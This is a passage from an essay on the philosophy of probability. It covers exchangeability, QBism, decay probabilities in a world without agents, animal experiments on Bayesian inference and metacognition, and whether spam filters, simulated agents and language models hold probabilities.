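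De Finetti explained talk of an unknown chance with a theorem he published in 1937. Suppose each atom of a newly made isotope either decays within an hour (D) or doesn't (N). A physicist's beliefs about a series of these atoms are *exchangeable* if the order of the results makes no difference to her. She then gives DDN, DND and NDD the same probability, because each contains two decays and one survival.

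If her beliefs would be exchangeable for a series of any length, the theorem states that there is exactly one distribution q over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that

p(a particular series of n results with k decays) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ q(θ) dθ,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The right-hand side is what someone would calculate if she thought that every atom had the same unknown chance θ of decaying, independently of the others, and q expressed her opinion about θ. The left-hand side mentions only her beliefs about what the atoms will do. She may therefore calculate as if there were a fixed unknown chance, without believing that there is one.

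In a simple case, q puts half its weight on θ = 0.2 and half on θ = 0.6, so the integral becomes an average of two terms. Her probabilities for the first two atoms are then:

| Results | If θ = 0.2 | If θ = 0.6 | Her probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| DN | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| ND | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| NN | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Her probability that the first atom decays is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. If it decays, her probability for the second rises to 0.20/0.40 = 0.50. So exchangeability lets her learn from experience. If she had treated the atoms as independent and given each a probability of 0.40, her probability for the second would have stayed at 0.40 after the first decayed.

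After 100 atoms, of which 22 have decayed, the physicist's odds on θ = 0.2 against θ = 0.6 are nearly ten trillion to one, and she gives the next atom a probability of 0.20. A colleague who started with only 1% of his weight on 0.2 now agrees with her almost exactly. They might say that they have discovered the chance of decay, but a personalist will say that their opinions have converged. Someone who began with an even spread over all values of θ would give the next atom 23/102, or about 0.23. The first two physicists can't settle on that figure however many atoms they count, because they ruled out every value except 0.2 and 0.6.

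The condition about series of any length matters because, as *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) notes, a short exchangeable series may not fit the formula. If the physicist knows that exactly one of two atoms will decay, she gives DN and ND a probability of 1/2 each, so order makes no difference to her. But no q gives these figures, because q would have to put all its weight on θ = 0 to make DD impossible and all of it on θ = 1 to make NN impossible. The formula is still a good approximation for a few atoms out of many. If she knows that exactly 500 of 1,000 atoms will decay, her probability that the first two both decay is about 0.2497, compared with 0.25 for a fixed chance of one half.

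Exchangeability is also an opinion that coherence doesn't require. Someone who thought that atoms wore out with age would expect old ones to decay sooner, so the order of the atoms in the series would matter to her. To apply laboratory counts to the atom in the dust, a physicist has to regard that atom as one more trial of the same kind, although it was drifting in space eight billion years ago. She may have excellent reasons for this, but if she suspected that the laws of physics had changed since then, she could reject the 14% and still be coherent.

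Shared evidence does not always produce agreement. In an example from DeBrota and Stacey, two physicists start with different but compatible quantum states for a pair of particles. After seeing the same result for the first particle, they can become certain of opposite results for the second.

Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold, in a passage that Brown and Ben Porath quote, doubt that the theorem removes chance. They think a person with exchangeable beliefs has implicit beliefs about chances, or at least about something that plays the same role. A personalist can reply that θ needn't be a chance. In an endless exchangeable series, the physicist is certain that the share of decays will settle down to some value, and q can express her opinion about that value, which is a fact about the atoms. This reply is good but limited, because the universe has a finite number of uranium atoms and nobody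 will ever observe an endless series of them.

Believers in chance also need personal probabilities. If each atom has a 14% chance of decaying in a billion years, all of the next thousand could still decay in that time. De Finetti pointed out that this differs from ordinary experimental error, because the theory of probability itself allows any frequency. A physicist who infers a half-life from a count therefore relies on her confidence that her sample isn't a fluke. The low chance of a fluke supports that confidence only if she may base her beliefs on chances, which is the step the Principal Principle describes.

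### Waste that outlives its designers

QBists face a further problem, because they say that quantum probabilities concern the agent's own future experiences. Myrvold challenged this claim by asking about the nuclear waste store. If the claim is right, it might be a mistake to use quantum mechanics for decays after the designer's death. Ramsey's kind of personalist can answer easily, since she can bet today on an event after her death and leave the ticket to her heirs.

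DeBrota and Stacey's answer, that the agent may be a lasting community, works for a few centuries. But plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so three-quarters of it will remain after 10,000 years. No scientific community has lasted nearly that long, and anyone designing a store for plutonium has to consider that people may forget what is in it.

They have another reply that doesn't need a lasting community. An agent can ask what she would expect to find if she performed an extremely long experiment, just as she can for an extremely expensive one. She might imagine extending her life by replacing her neurons with tiny machines. She may find this implausible, but quantum theory doesn't rule out her having probabilities for the result, and she holds those probabilities now.

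Suppose, though, that the last person dies in the year 3000 and nothing else capable of expecting anything ever appears. The community will have no experience of the plutonium in the year 12,000. The designer can still ask what she would find if she were there with a Geiger counter, but then the world would not be empty. Nobody thinks a visitor would affect the rate of decay, but that is a belief about how plutonium behaves without visitors, not about anyone's experience.

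The betting definition of belief also fails here. A ticket that pays only if nobody is left to collect the money is worthless, however probable its owner thinks that outcome is. This is an extreme version of the rain bettor's problem, where money was worth more to her in wet weather. A personalist might replace the money with something the bettor values for its own sake, such as the survival of a forest. The personalist could also appeal to accuracy, since a belief about an empty world can be more or less accurate even if nobody is ever paid.

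The lifeless past is easier to bet on because it leaves traces. If a dust grain contained a million atoms of uranium-238, a physicist would expect about 144,000 to decay in a billion years, give or take a few hundred, and nearly all of those to have become lead by now. If the grain survives, a chemist can measure the lead and settle the bet.

For most personalists, that is enough, because each atom either decayed or didn't, and they have beliefs about which. QBists have more to explain, because they hold that a measurement has no result until an agent experiences one. If this applied to every event, it would be unclear which event in the dust the 14% probability was about. *QBism and Relational Quantum Mechanics compared* (2021) says that QBism leaves room for an underlying reality that might exist without agents or probabilities. Fuchs and Stacey have tentatively suggested that something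 like measurement goes on everywhere, which would also help, since a decay could then be an event in its own right. Until QBists say more about such events, their answer about the lifeless past is less complete than de Finetti's.

In *Quantum Measurement without Ontology*, Healey (2026) offers a middle view. He thinks a probability can be objective without being a physical thing, but is always relative to an *agent-situation*, which is a region of space and time together with whatever anyone there could find out. Nobody has to be there, but anyone who had been beside the dust grain eight billion years ago should have assigned the atom 14%, based on the information that could have reached that place. Healey extends this even to an imagined world that never contains agents, since the person applying quantum theory to it is in our world.

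Healey's view resembles evidential probability, except that it uses the evidence available at a place instead of the evidence someone has. It fits the way physicists talk about the early universe better than the personalist answer does. But Healey says that these probabilities are objective because physicists treat them as norms, teach them to students, and criticise anyone who departs from them. This explains why a physicist today would be wrong to say 20%, but it explains less well why 14% was the better guide where there were no physicists and no norms.

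### Why the rates would have been the same

If nobody had ever existed, about half of all uranium-238 atoms would still have decayed over any period of 4.47 billion years. A personalist can believe this as firmly as anyone else, because it is a claim about atoms and not about probability. But she finds it harder to explain why it would have happened.

Timpson (2008), in *Quantum Bayesianism*, examines this difficulty more carefully than most critics. He says that merely asserting that half-lives must be objective begs the question. His own objection concerns why data are useful. Suppose a physicist who has counted decays prices tickets on uranium atoms at £0.14, while a rival who ignores the data sells them at £0.05. She will almost certainly do better than he does over the next thousand tickets. Her success is easy to understand if she learned from the data how strongly the circumstances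 favour decay. But if there is no such fact, and her counting only replaced one opinion with another, it is a mystery why the new opinion should serve her better. Timpson considers the reply that people who learn from data just do better, but he thinks it gives up on explaining their success.

However, believers in chance must also assume that nature will carry on as before, because a 14% chance in the past doesn't guarantee a 14% chance tomorrow. Michael Strevens, whom Brown and Ben Porath quote, says that mathematics and logic alone can't connect the past with the future. Still, chance gives past and future decays a common source, and personalists offer nothing in its place.

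Carbon-14 has a far longer half-life than other light isotopes that decay in the same way, and standard calculations had predicted a much shorter one. In 2011 Pieter Maris and colleagues used a supercomputer to model the forces between the particles in the nucleus more fully, and could then account for the long half-life. Most physicists would say this calculation showed why carbon-14 lasts so long. For a QBist, it shows which expectations about decay fit with other expectations about the nucleus. Timpson objects to this kind of answer in the case of sodium, where we want to know why it conducts electricity and not just why people should *expect* it to.

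DeBrota and Stacey answer that critics have too narrow an idea of explanation. Newton gave no mechanism for gravity and no reason why there should be six planets, though Kepler thought he had found one. When physicists explain why a rock is solid, they are partly predicting that it will resist if someone squeezes it, so the explanation involved agents from the start. This is a fair account of how we test for solidity, but it is less convincing for a rock that nobody will ever squeeze, which presumably holds together for the same reasons as any other.

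The philosopher David Glick defended QBism in 2021 by treating quantum theory as a set of norms that bind agents only in a world relevantly like ours. He accepted that QBists can say very little about what makes our world one where these norms apply, and called it a brute fact. In *The Limit and Its Ground* (2026), Wiltsche objects that Glick's account is circular, because it describes the relevant worlds as those where quantum theory is a good guide for agents. This circularity is especially unhelpful for a world that has no agents to guide.

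Believers in chance can derive uranium's chance of decaying from deeper laws, but they can't otherwise explain why it has one. Personalists stop explaining sooner, and some also claim more than they need to. In Timpson's sketch of QBism, nothing about the world at one time makes any later event even probable. Zwirn argues that QBists could consistently call objective probabilities unknowable and leave them out of quantum theory, but that they have no grounds for denying that any exist. A more modest personalist could accept that something about uranium keeps its decay steady, whether or not anyone is watching, but decline to call it a probability. A believer in chance would reply that this something is what he means by chance, and the personalist could fairly ask him to explain what it is.

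### What a chance would be

Fuchs mocks objective chance as a "ghostly spirit" that accompanies each event and nudges it into happening. Saying that uranium decays at a steady rate because it has a propensity to do so is a little like saying that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. Chances are less mysterious on Lewis's account, but they can't explain why decays are so regular, because they are a summary of those decays.

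Another option is to define chance by its effect on belief. Brown and Ben Porath report that Wallace takes chance to be whatever fills the role of chance in the Principal Principle. Strevens had already argued in 1999 that such a definition isn't enough, because we also need to show that the world contains something it is rational to match our beliefs to. Myrvold goes further and argues that the principle is only about our beliefs about chances, and would hold even if there were no chances. If he is right, the principle can't help show that the atom in the dust had a chance of decaying.

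Wallace and Simon Saunders think the many-worlds reading of quantum theory supplies what is missing. On this reading, every possible result happens in its own branch of reality, and the quantum state determines each branch's weight. After a billion years, the branches in which the uranium atom has decayed have a total weight of about 0.14. In 1999 David Deutsch argued, from principles of rational choice, that someone who accepts the theory should bet as if these weights were probabilities, and Wallace later made the argument more rigorous. The weights don't depend on anyone's beliefs, and the forces in the nucleus determine how fast they change. This account of chance is more definite than Popper's or Lewis's, though it requires us to accept an enormous number of branches.

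Brown and Ben Porath are not persuaded that the argument establishes objective chances. They think it shows how a rational agent should treat the weights, and that Wallace and Saunders have to presuppose the Principal Principle to call the weights chances. Deutsch himself held that statements about probability ultimately refer to the behaviour of rational decision makers. On his view, the universe eight billion years ago had branches and weights but no probabilities.

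## What experiments show about animals

Animals lived on Earth for hundreds of millions of years before anyone calculated a probability. If a bee or an ape can hold a probability, then personal probabilities are much older than people and could have existed in a world without them. Savage allowed for this possibility, but Fuchs was sure that ants don't use probability as a norm.

The experiments bear on whether an animal can act as if it updated by Bayes's rule, have some measure of how sure it is, or give up a belief when it finds that its reason for the belief was bad. Only the last ability comes close to what a strict personalist requires, which is that the holder of a probability can find and fix conflicts among its beliefs.

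### Bees and woodpeckers

In 2009 Biernaskie and two colleagues trained bumblebees on patches of 12 artificial flowers. For some bees, every patch had five rewarding flowers. For others, half the patches had one and half had nine, so the average was also five. Each bee visited at least 45 patches in two or three hours.

Suppose a bee in the mixed environment starts with even odds that a patch is rich, then finds nothing in its first two flowers and a reward in the third. Bayes's rule now gives a probability of about 0.33 that the patch is rich. A second reward raises this to 1, because poor patches have only one. Seven more rewards must remain, so the bee should be most reluctant to leave just after its second. Where every patch has five rewards, each find leaves one fewer, so the bee should become steadily more willing to leave. Valone (2024), in *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like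 estimation in animals*, a survey that extends his 2006 one, reports that the bees behaved as predicted in both environments.

Lima (1984) ran a similar experiment with wild downy woodpeckers. Over several weeks the birds learned about patches with 24 covered holes. In each environment half the patches were empty. The others had food in all 24 holes in one environment, 12 in another and six in the third. The most efficient policy was to leave a patch after finding one, three or six empty holes respectively, and the birds left after about one, four and six. If the patches with food are half full, Bayes's rule gives a probability of 0.90 that a patch is empty after three empty holes. If they are a quarter full, it gives 0.88 after six. So a bird following the best policy in these two environments would leave when it was about 90% sure there was no food.

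Another kind of test compares how much food an animal leaves in a rich patch and in a poor one. An animal that first expects an average patch will underrate the rich one and leave too much food in it. Valone counts nine species of birds and mammals whose use of food patches matches Bayesian predictions in this kind of test. In one of these studies, 24 degus (South American rodents) fed every day from two trays of sand, one with 12 grams of food and the other with 8. For the first four days they searched both trays equally. From the fifth day they worked harder at the rich tray but still left too much in it, as a Bayesian would. By the seventeenth they had learned which tray was which and ate both down to the same level. Not every species does this well. According to *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*, bluegill fish do not adjust the timing of their departure from a patch the way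 bumblebees do.

### A good fit without a calculation

A woodpecker could match the Bayesian model without having any opinion about what the holes contain. It might have learned only a number, such as "leave after four misses", by trying different numbers on dozens of patches and keeping the one that yielded the most food. The bees could also have learned by trial and error that more food usually follows a second reward. Valone accepts that the bumblebee study can't rule out other explanations, because it didn't compare the Bayesian model with any rival.

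Some alternatives to Bayesian updating need hardly any memory. *Trust your gut* (Higginson and colleagues, 2018) models a small bird that has to survive the winter while food becomes scarce or plentiful without warning. A bird that used only its fat reserves to decide how hard to search survived almost as often as one that used Bayes's rule, unless conditions changed quickly. A fat bird has probably had plenty of food, so its reserves are a rough record of past conditions.

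However, a simple mechanism doesn't prove that the animal has no degrees of belief, since even the two-dial coin counter followed Bayes's rule exactly. A better way to distinguish an expectation from a learned habit is to test the animal in a situation where it has had no chance to learn a habit.

Rakoczy and colleagues (2014) gave great apes such a test. An ape looked at two glass jars, each holding a mixture of food it liked and food it didn't. The experimenter drew one piece from each jar, keeping it hidden, and let the ape choose between them. One jar had 12 good pieces and 3 bad ones, and the other had 100 good and 400 bad. Apes of all four species preferred the piece from the first jar, even on the first trial, although the second jar held far more good food.

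Animals that choose the jar with the better odds might only be avoiding the jar with the most bad food. Tests on six kea, a New Zealand parrot, addressed this possibility with two pairs of jars. In one pair, each jar held 63 bad tokens, but one held 57 good tokens and the other 3. In the other pair, each jar held 20 good tokens, but one held 4 bad tokens and the other 100. Four of the six birds did better than chance on both pairs. Giraffes passed versions of the same tests that used food. Neither avoiding the most bad items nor seeking the most good ones works for both pairs, so the simplest explanation is that these animals expect a good piece more strongly from one jar than from the other.

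### Monkeys that decline a test

An animal might expect things more or less strongly without being able to tell how sure it is. In 2001 Robert Hampton looked for this ability in rhesus monkeys. *Play It Again* (Foote, 2010) describes his method. A monkey saw an image on a touch screen and then waited. On some trials it could choose to take a memory test or decline it, and on others it had to take the test. The test showed the original image among three others, and the monkey earned a peanut for touching the original. If it declined the test, it was guaranteed a food it liked less.

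Hampton's monkeys remembered less after longer delays, and they also declined the test more often. Sometimes he showed no image, so there was nothing to remember. The monkeys declined these tests more often than normal ones, starting in the first session. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports the same pattern in monkeys that had to remember which of two images had come first. These monkeys avoided the harder tests and were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take.

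The safe food works like the price of a ticket. If it is worth 0.6 of a peanut to the monkey, the monkey does best to take the test only when its probability of being right is above 0.6. We don't know how much the monkey values the safe food, so, as with the bird that chose between seeds and a grub, we can't infer an exact degree of belief from one choice. But the two foods stay the same from trial to trial, so if a monkey declines the test more often after a long delay, the most likely explanation is a lower expectation of success rather than a change in tastes.

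Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet after they had answered. As *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes it, a monkey saw six pictures, had to find one of them among nine, and then touched one of two icons. The first icon gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The second gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often when they had been right.

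### What a rat can learn from pellets

Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted Hampton's method for rats in 2007. A rat heard a 2- to 8-second burst of noise and had to press one lever if it was short and another if it was long. A correct press earned six pellets and a wrong one earned nothing. On two-thirds of the trials, the rat could instead decline the test and collect three pellets. Rats declined more often when the noise's length was near the middle of the range. On these harder trials, they were also less accurate when they had to take the test than when they chose to.

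A rat with no idea how long the noise was could press a lever at random and get six pellets half the time, or three on average. Declining therefore never yielded more pellets on average than guessing. A rat that declined must have preferred three certain pellets to an even chance of six. This is plausible, because Valone reports that most of the species researchers have tested prefer a steady reward to a variable one with the same average.

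More seriously, ordinary reward learning could produce the same results, as J. David Smith and three colleagues showed with a model in 2008. In training, a rat acquires a strong tendency to press one lever after the shortest noise and the other after the longest. Both tendencies are weaker for noises in between. Declining always brings some reward, so the rat also has a mild tendency to decline that is the same for every noise. If the rat acts on its strongest tendency, it will decline when a noise is near the middle.

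The model also explains why rats do better on tests they choose to take. A noise of 3.6 seconds will sometimes seem to the rat like 3 seconds and sometimes like 4. If the rat declines when the noise seems like 4, the noise will have seemed clearly short in most of the tests it takes, so its accuracy on those tests will be high, though it knows nothing about its own state of mind.

Reward learning explains the behaviour of Hampton's monkeys less easily, because they chose before they saw the test images, and nothing on the screen showed whether their memory had faded. It could still explain their choices if a faint memory is itself a cue, like a middling noise, and the monkeys had learned to decline the test when they noticed it. But a monkey that does this is using the state of its own memory to predict whether it will succeed, which is much of what we mean when we say that a person knows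 how sure she is.

Foote answered the reward-learning model with a new experiment on rats. Instead of declining a test, a rat could choose to hear the noise again. Foote assumed that a rat is sometimes in a bad state for judging noises, perhaps because its attention has wandered. A rat that can detect this will ask for a repeat mainly when it is in a bad state. If the experimenter makes it listen again at random, it will often have been in a good state already. So on hard noises, such a rat should be more accurate after a forced repeat than after a chosen one. Foote found this pattern, and her simulation of the reward-learning model didn't produce it. In a less encouraging 2023 pilot study, *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, none of the four rats looked for useful information ahead of time.

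### How long a rat will wait

In 2008 Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and colleagues looked for signs of confidence in the brains of rats that had to decide which of two odours was stronger in a mixture. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired much more vigorously in difficult tests than in easy ones. Mainen thought the firing reflected how uncertain the rat was about getting its reward.

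A signal that varies with difficulty might have no effect on what the rat does. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, therefore had ten rats bet time on their choices. After choosing the left or right port, a rat had to wait there for a drop of water, which came after a random delay if the choice was correct. After a wrong choice no water came, and the rat had to decide when to leave. In 10 to 15 per cent of trials the experimenters also withheld the water after a correct choice, to see how long the rat would wait.

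Let C be the rat's probability that it chose correctly, τ the average delay before water, and k the number of drops per second it could expect by leaving and starting again. The waiting time that earns the most water is then

τ × ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ) ].

The first fraction is the odds that the rat is right, so a surer rat should wait longer. If the delay averages 1.5 seconds and starting again yields one drop every 15 seconds, a rat that is 90% sure should wait about 6.6 seconds, and one that is 60% sure about 3.9 seconds. Each second without water is evidence that the choice was wrong, and in both cases the rat should leave when its probability of being right has fallen to 10%.

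The rats' waiting times fitted this model well. The rats waited longer when they were more likely to be right. For easy mixtures, they waited longer than usual after correct choices but gave up sooner than usual after mistakes, although they had no sign of which choices were mistakes. A habit of waiting a set time for each mixture couldn't produce this difference. When Lak and colleagues inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, waiting times no longer followed confidence properly, but the rats chose between the odours as accurately as before.

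A habit attached to how the mixture *smelled to the rat* might still explain the rat's behavior, since a rat that misjudges an easy mixture has presumably smelled something close to an even blend. But Lak and colleagues' model also calculates confidence from how far the perceived mixture is from even, so the two explanations differ mainly in whether we call the result confidence. Someone who thinks a degree of belief is whatever determines how much a creature will stake on an outcome would say the rat has one, because it stakes seconds of waiting on its choice.

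### The stone and the leaf

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees consider why they believed something, which a monkey that declines a test or a rat that gives up waiting need not do. At a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, they hid pieces of apple in boxes. According to ScienceAlert, seeing the apple through a clear side of the box counted as strong evidence, and hearing a rattle or seeing crumbs counted as weak evidence.

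In the first two experiments, 15 chimpanzees received a clue about one box, chose, received a clue about the other box, and chose again. They switched more often when the weaker clue came first, but this might only reflect a fixed preference for seeing over hearing. In a later experiment, the second clue was either the same piece of food rattling again or the sound of another piece dropping into the box. The new sound changed more choices, as it should, because a repeat of the same rattle adds little or no information.

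In the last experiment, the researchers took away the reason for a choice. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a matching experiment with 22 animals. A chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which would explain the rattle, or a leaf, which wouldn't. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like an apple through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a screen that either had a picture of an apple on it or was fully transparent. The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the stone or the picture. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that, across the Science study's five experiments, rational choices were two or three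 times as common as the alternatives.

The leaf is a control. If the chimpanzees had simply disliked any box that produced something inedible, the leaf should have put them off as much as the stone did.

### Does the chimpanzee think about its reasons?

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence "within a reflective process". Jan Engelmann, one of the team, said in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agreed that the chimpanzees have a complex kind of awareness but was agnostic about what they are reflecting on, since they have no language in which to state a belief.

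Ordinary conditioning may be enough to explain the switch. Suppose a chimpanzee thinks the apple is equally likely to be in either box, and gives a probability of 0.1 to there being a stone in the first box, wherever the apple is. The first box will rattle if it holds an apple or a stone. When it rattles, the probability that it holds the apple rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. If the experimenter then takes out a stone, the probability falls back to 0.5, because the stone would have made the box rattle with or without the apple. Even slight evidence for the other box is then enough to make switching the better choice. If the experimenter takes out a leaf instead, the probability stays at 0.91, because a leaf would not have made the box rattle. This explanation needs only probabilities about apples, stones and noises, not about the chimpanzee's own beliefs or reasons.

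So a creature could respond correctly to the stone without any idea of what a belief is. The philosopher Frank Hofmann rejects the argument that responding to such undermining evidence requires the concept of a belief. He holds that a subject can respond to reasons without reflecting on them. The chimpanzees' achievement still isn't small, since they must understand that a stone could have made the noise. But the experiment doesn't establish that, besides thinking "the stone made the noise", they also thought "my reason was bad".

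*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* also describes a newer experiment on disagreement. A chimpanzee chose a box, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor choose the other one. It could see whether the competitor had looked at evidence, but not what the evidence was. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it. This is harder to explain by thoughts about stones and apples, because the chimpanzee had to take account of what another animal could know. The statistical support is weaker, though, because luck alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time.

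Less is known about dogs. *Nonverbal Rationality?* tested 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-old children with informants whose actions were either reliable or unreliable signs of where a reward was. All three groups responded unselectively to unreliability, though to different degrees. Since the children did so too, the result doesn't show that dogs lack something every human has.

### Ants, dogs and apes on each view

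On a behavioural view, many animals qualify. Ramsey's chicken does so just by avoiding the wrong caterpillars. Valone reports that Bayesian models describe the choices of several ant species well, so an ant would also have degrees of belief, if only vague ones. Dogs and apes make more varied choices, so an observer could narrow their probabilities further. If beliefs are instead inner states, the evidence is better for rats than for any of these animals, because Lak and colleagues found that rats' use of confidence depends on a particular part of the brain.

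For a believer in evidential probability, the chimpanzee's evidence supports the rattling box until the stone appears, whatever the chimpanzee chooses. The experiments matter to this view mainly because they help to show what an animal knows and whether it responds correctly. A QBist may already count all three as agents. The experiments could add evidence that one of them uses probability theory as a norm, but so far they haven't.

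These experiments give a strict personalist no reason to count the ant as able to hold a probability, and little reason to count the dog. The chimpanzee is a much better candidate. However, dropping a belief because the evidence for it no longer holds is different from recognizing that two of one's beliefs are inconsistent, and different again from treating the inconsistency as a mistake.

### A Dutch book for chimpanzees

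To find out whether apes follow a norm of coherence, an experimenter needs to study an ape that breaks it and see whether the ape corrects itself on noticing. Animals that already behave coherently don't settle the question, because they may be unable to do otherwise. Similarly, a driver who keeps to the speed limit may be following it, or her old car may be unable to go any faster. We could find out by giving her a faster car and seeing whether she slowed down when she noticed she was over the limit.

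Suppose a chimpanzee has learned to trade grapes for tokens. A red token earns five grapes if the apple is in the left box, and a blue one earns five if it is in the right box. On separate days, the chimpanzee will trade three grapes for either token. The experimenter now offers both together for six grapes, though the pair can earn only five. A chimpanzee that relied on reward learning would accept the trade, lose a grape each time and gradually stop, whereas one that recognized the guaranteed loss would refuse the first offer.

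Refusing might only mean that the chimpanzee could tell six grapes from five. So the experimenter should sell the tokens singly again. If the chimpanzee still gives three grapes for each, it has avoided a bad bargain without changing its valuations. If it now gives three for one and two for the other, it has changed what it thinks a token is worth, without a loss having taught it to. It would be even more like the rain bettor if it first looked for another clue to which price was wrong. *Great Apes and Human Children Rationally Monitor their Decisions* (O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues, 2022) gives some reason to think that it might.

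The experimenter would also need to test children and adults. Many people would probably refuse the pair and then keep paying three for each.

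## Whether filters, computers and language models hold probabilities

Schack pointed out in a note to Fuchs that if a Bayesian spam filter can be an agent, so can a quantum computer. One can accept this conditional and still deny that either is an agent. The filter is still a useful case because it calculates with Bayes's rule, whereas an observer had to interpret the stone's changing temperature as following the rule.

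### The filter's 93%

Suppose 40% of the mail that reaches an office is spam, and the word "refund" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of other mail. A new message contains the word. The filter calculates

p(spam given "refund") = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.60) = 0.08/0.086 ≈ 0.93,

and moves the message to the junk folder because the result is above 0.90. This 93% could belong to the filter, to its maker or to the person whose mail it sorts.

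The best reason for attributing the probability to the filter is that no person holds it yet. The maker has never seen the message and the reader hasn't opened it, but the filter stores the number and uses it to determine what happens to the message. The number will also change as the reader marks more messages as spam. An observer doesn't need an interpretation map to find it, because the programmer labelled it "probability of spam". But the label was her choice, and the program would run the same way if she had called the two piles "urgent" and "not urgent".

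The filter's maker arguably holds the probability, because she chose the assumptions. Many filters treat words as independent within each kind of mail. If "refund" and "claim" always appear together in this office, the second word adds no information, but the filter multiplies it in anyway and arrives at 99.6%. The filter is still coherent, since 99.6% follows correctly from a bad assumption. The maker has to notice the problem and fix it. But she has no opinion about this particular message. At most, she expects about 93 in every 100 messages with this score to be spam.

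The reader has the most at stake. A threshold of 0.90 makes sense if losing a good message is nine times as bad for her as receiving a piece of spam. But the 93% need not be her opinion either. For her, the filter's output is data, like the falling barometer. If she handles refunds, and 15% of her genuine mail contains the word, her probability that the message is spam should be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%.

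A strict personalist therefore doesn't need to treat the filter as holding a probability, because its maker is responsible for the assumptions and the reader decides how far to trust the result. On a behavioural view, the filter has a very limited sort of belief, since the probability it calculates controls what it does. QBism excludes computers that follow a look-up table. A filter that learns isn't quite such a computer, but there is no sign that misfiling a message matters to it. Running the same calculation on a quantum computer wouldn't change any of this.

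### Simulated agents

The programs in *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* (DeBrota and Love, 2021) come closer to the QBist idea of an agent. Each simulated agent has a probability and a utility for each result of its possible actions, and is supposed to choose the action with the highest expected utility. In one simulation, an agent learns the bias of a coin from repeated tosses. In another, an agent receives a series of identical quantum systems, makes one of three measurements on each, and uses the Born rule to learn what state to assign to them. Agents can also interact, and then one agent's expectations fix how likely each result is for the other.

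DeBrota and Love's simulated agents are coherent by construction, so none of them has to choose between 0.60 and 0.55. They idealise the agents to separate the consequences of a norm from those of failing to meet it. They write, "We feign no physical mechanism for agency," and say that they are not aiming at realism. They assume agency in order to study what agents would do. They keep QBism's definition of an agent, but a programmer supplies the utilities. If she reversed their signs, the simulated agent would pursue whatever it had avoided, and it is hard to see who would be worse off.

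### An artificial friend for Wigner

Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel proposed in 2023 to use a program as a real observer in a Wigner's friend experiment. Nobody could isolate a human friend well enough to treat her as a quantum system and undo her measurement. But if the friend were a human-level artificial intelligence (AI) running on a quantum computer, an experimenter could in principle let it observe a result and then run the whole computation backwards.

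A theorem by Wiseman and his colleagues states that six assumptions and the predictions of quantum theory can't all be true. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) lists the assumptions. The two technological ones are that human-level AI can run on a digital computer and that large, fast quantum computers are possible. Another is that a random choice is uncorrelated with relevant events outside its possible influence. The other three are that thoughts depend on physical processes in a brain or computer, that my communicable thoughts are absolutely real, and that anyone who shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine has thoughts as real as mine. Wiseman and his colleagues call this last assumption Friendliness.

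*Beyond relationalism in quantum theory* (2023) quotes a passage that describes these thoughts as observations taking a second or less. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel from the Earth to the Moon, so at that distance no signal could pass between the two sides during such a thought. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA case study, gives the Earth–Moon distance as the minimum separation and says the quantum computer and the AI seem feasible within decades. In a proof-of-principle experiment, a single photon served as the friend.

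Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, objects that displaying human-level ability isn't enough, because he thinks the reasons for accepting Friendliness require the AI to be conscious. A QBist would object for a different reason, since she holds that the friend's result is real for the friend and not for everyone.

Neither objection settles whether the AI could hold a probability. An AI with human-level ability could presumably see that 0.60 and 0.55 conflict and find a reason to change one of them. If a strict personalist requires only this, the AI would qualify even if it were not conscious. If she also requires the AI to regard the conflict as its own mistake, its ability alone doesn't show that it meets that requirement.

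### Three numbers from a language model

Language models already do some of what this imagined AI would do. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). It produces an answer by selecting one token after another. When people speak of "the model's probability" of rain, they may mean the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next word after "Will it rain tomorrow?", the confidence it states when asked, or the odds implied by the bets it accepts.

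A model's next-word probability is the easiest number to misread as the probability of an event. Someone who is 70% sure it will rain, when asked for a one-word best guess on whether it will, should say "Yes" every time. A model that answered the same way would give "Yes" a probability of 1 without being certain of rain. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that next-word probabilities are a poor guide to the probabilities of events, because different uses of a model call for different distributions over words. They recommend having the model include a probability in its answer.

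Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine whether any of the usual measures reveals a degree of belief. They argue that scientists who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally, as a claim about a mental state. They think it plausible that models have such states, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also think current measures may be so unreliable that most attributions are false even if models have degrees of belief.

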